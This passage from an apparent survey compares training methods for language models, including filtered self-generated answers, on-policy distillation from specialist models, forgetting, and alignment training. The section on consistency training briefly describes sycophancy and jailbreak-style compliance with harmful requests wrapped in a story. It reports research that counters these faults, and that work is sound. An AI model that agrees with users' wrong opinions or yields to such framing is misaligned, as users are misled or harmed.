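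Microsoft AI found that including wrong answers made little difference, whereas in *daVinci-Agency*, GLM-4.6 did far worse without the filter. One likely reason is that GLM-4.6 was learning from its own attempts, so all the new information had to come from the filter. Microsoft AI's answers came from a much stronger model than the one being trained, so even the wrong ones could show how to reason at length.

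#### What the model still forgot

Even when trained on filtered answers from its own descendant, the model could lose its ability to handle long contexts during step 3, especially when the answers came from runs with a shorter length limit. Microsoft AI countered this by mixing in data from mid-training. A model can apparently lose an ability that the kept answers never exercise, regardless of which model generated them.

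The last stage had a similar problem even though the model was training on recent samples. Reasoning on complex tasks slowly got worse unless Microsoft AI kept some science and coding problems in the mixture and allowed answers of up to 128,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning caused almost no forgetting in the controlled experiments, but those runs were much shorter, so this result is a useful check on them.

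The merging in step 5 also depended on the mixture. Helpfulness and safety made up 33% of the examples but 2% of the tokens, while science and coding made up 89% of the tokens. Microsoft AI found that balancing the number of examples mattered, and that the imbalance in tokens did no harm in practice.

### On-policy distillation for merging specialists

Other developers in 2026 merge specialists without a filter. The change is easiest to see at DeepSeek. For the model in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained an expert for each domain, used rejection sampling to collect their good answers, and fine-tuned the pre-trained model on the result. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it trained more than ten experts, but the student writes the answers and the experts supply token probabilities. The loss is

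L = Σ wᵢ KL(π ‖ πᵢ),

where πᵢ is expert i and wᵢ is its weight. DeepSeek's stated reason is that averaging the experts' weights, or training one model on all domains with reinforcement learning, often lowers performance.

Similar pipelines appear in *Motif 3* (2026), *InfiX-V1* (2026) and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the last two from November.

| Model | Specialists | Writer of the training text | Training signal |
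|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | One per domain | Specialists, then a filter | Whole answers |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 3 | Specialists, then a filter | Whole answers |
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than 10 | Student | Probabilities of all possible next tokens |
| Motif 3 | 7 | Student | Probability of the token the student chose |
| InfiX-V1 | Several | Student | Probabilities of all possible next tokens |
| Beam | 2 | Student | Not given |

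Motif 3's student generates one answer per prompt, and the loss doesn't use a checker, so no answers are discarded. But the teachers must be available throughout training, and DeepSeek had to build a system that loads each one from shared storage when needed. DeepSeek also found that scoring only the chosen token, as Motif 3 does, makes the gradient noisy and often makes training unstable.

These pipelines still filter data, but at an earlier stage. InfiX-V1 begins with fine-tuning on public datasets and synthetic answers that must pass rules, execution checks and model graders. Beam's specialists start with a short round of SFT that teaches answer formats and tool syntax before reinforcement learning. Neither report describes this early data as the model's own filtered answers, so neither is a clear case of RFT.

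Song and Zheng describe how Nemotron-Cascade 2 used on-policy distillation to recover abilities lost during reinforcement learning. The model trained on one domain at a time, then learned from its own earlier checkpoints. Each teacher was a checkpoint that had been strong in some domain, and one was the model before any reinforcement learning. This is a form of self-distillation that uses earlier copies of the model instead of a filter.

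#### Was the switch worth it?

Some of the reported advantage of on-policy distillation comes from weak baselines. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) repeated four published comparisons and tuned SFT separately in each, which raised SFT's scores by 1.3 to 6.9 points. Keeping only the teachers' successful answers raised the scores by another 7.0, 4.4 and 0.6 points in three of the comparisons and lowered them by 0.8 in the fourth.

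The 7.0-point gain came from the only comparison in which the specialists had started from the student's own checkpoint, as they do in the production pipelines. This suggests that training on filtered answers is a much better way to merge specialists than its recent decline in use implies. But the three comparisons that showed gains used the same benchmarks for tuning and for the final scores, which inflates the results. The scores also measure only the merged skills, not which other capabilities the model retained.

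Long tasks are another reason to keep stored answers, because a student that writes its own text must carry out every task again and wait for the tools each time. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) therefore trains the student on the specialists' logged attempts. According to *ACLArena* (2026), Microsoft AI's approach is simpler and more stable than on-policy distillation, but it depends more on getting the mixture right and does less to correct the student's own mistakes.

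### Alignment training on a model's own answers

Developers also use self-generated answers to change how a model behaves. Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues introduced at OpenAI, teaches a model to reason about a written safety policy. The model writes its reasoning and reply with the policy in its context. According to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a reward model then filters the results, the model trains on those that pass, and reinforcement learning follows.

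Deliberative alignment removes the policy from the prompt during training, so the model has to recall it, just as STaR deletes the hint. Azarbal and colleagues found that this kind of training can spread unwanted reasoning to prompts without the removed text. Because deliberative alignment aims for reasoning to transfer this way, it depends heavily on the filter to remove unwanted reasoning. The 2026 paper uses a stronger model's reasoning to train a weaker one, so its experiments are ordinary distillation and don't test training on a model's own reasoning.

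Consistency training changes the prompt and needs no answer key. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) addresses two faults: agreeing with a user's wrong opinion, and obeying a harmful request because of the story around it. In the main method, the model answers a plain question, such as what 2 + 2 is, and is then trained to give the same answer when the user adds that they like the answer 5. The method relies on the plain prompt, rather than a filter, to produce good answers, so wrong answers can enter the training set.

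#### Fresh answers against older ones

Irpan and colleagues also ran the most direct test of freshness among these sources. They trained each of four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash for one epoch on answers it had just written. For comparison, they used SFT on existing GPT-3.5-Turbo answers to the same kind of questions. They measured how often each model resisted a wrong suggestion and how accurately it answered ordinary MMLU questions.

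The older answers gave worse results on both measures for every model, except that the smallest model resisted suggestions equally well with either set. Fresh answers did not lower MMLU accuracy, and they raised it by about two standard errors for the two 27B models. Irpan and colleagues conclude that old data can damage a model's abilities. They add that training on a stored dataset teaches a model the developer's old guidelines even after those have changed, a practical problem that the forgetting experiments do not address.

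A variant of the method supports the view that the old text was the cause. It uses no written answers, and instead trains the model's internal activations on the prompt to match its activations on the plain question. It reduced agreement with wrong suggestions about as well, and MMLU accuracy again rose in some models, so a model can learn to resist suggestions without losing knowledge.

But the older answers also came from a different and weaker model. Age, source or quality could each explain the lower scores, and quality is enough by itself, since training a model on worse answers to knowledge questions should make it worse at answering them. Answers from an earlier version of the same Gemma model, filtered to equal accuracy, would have isolated the effect of age.
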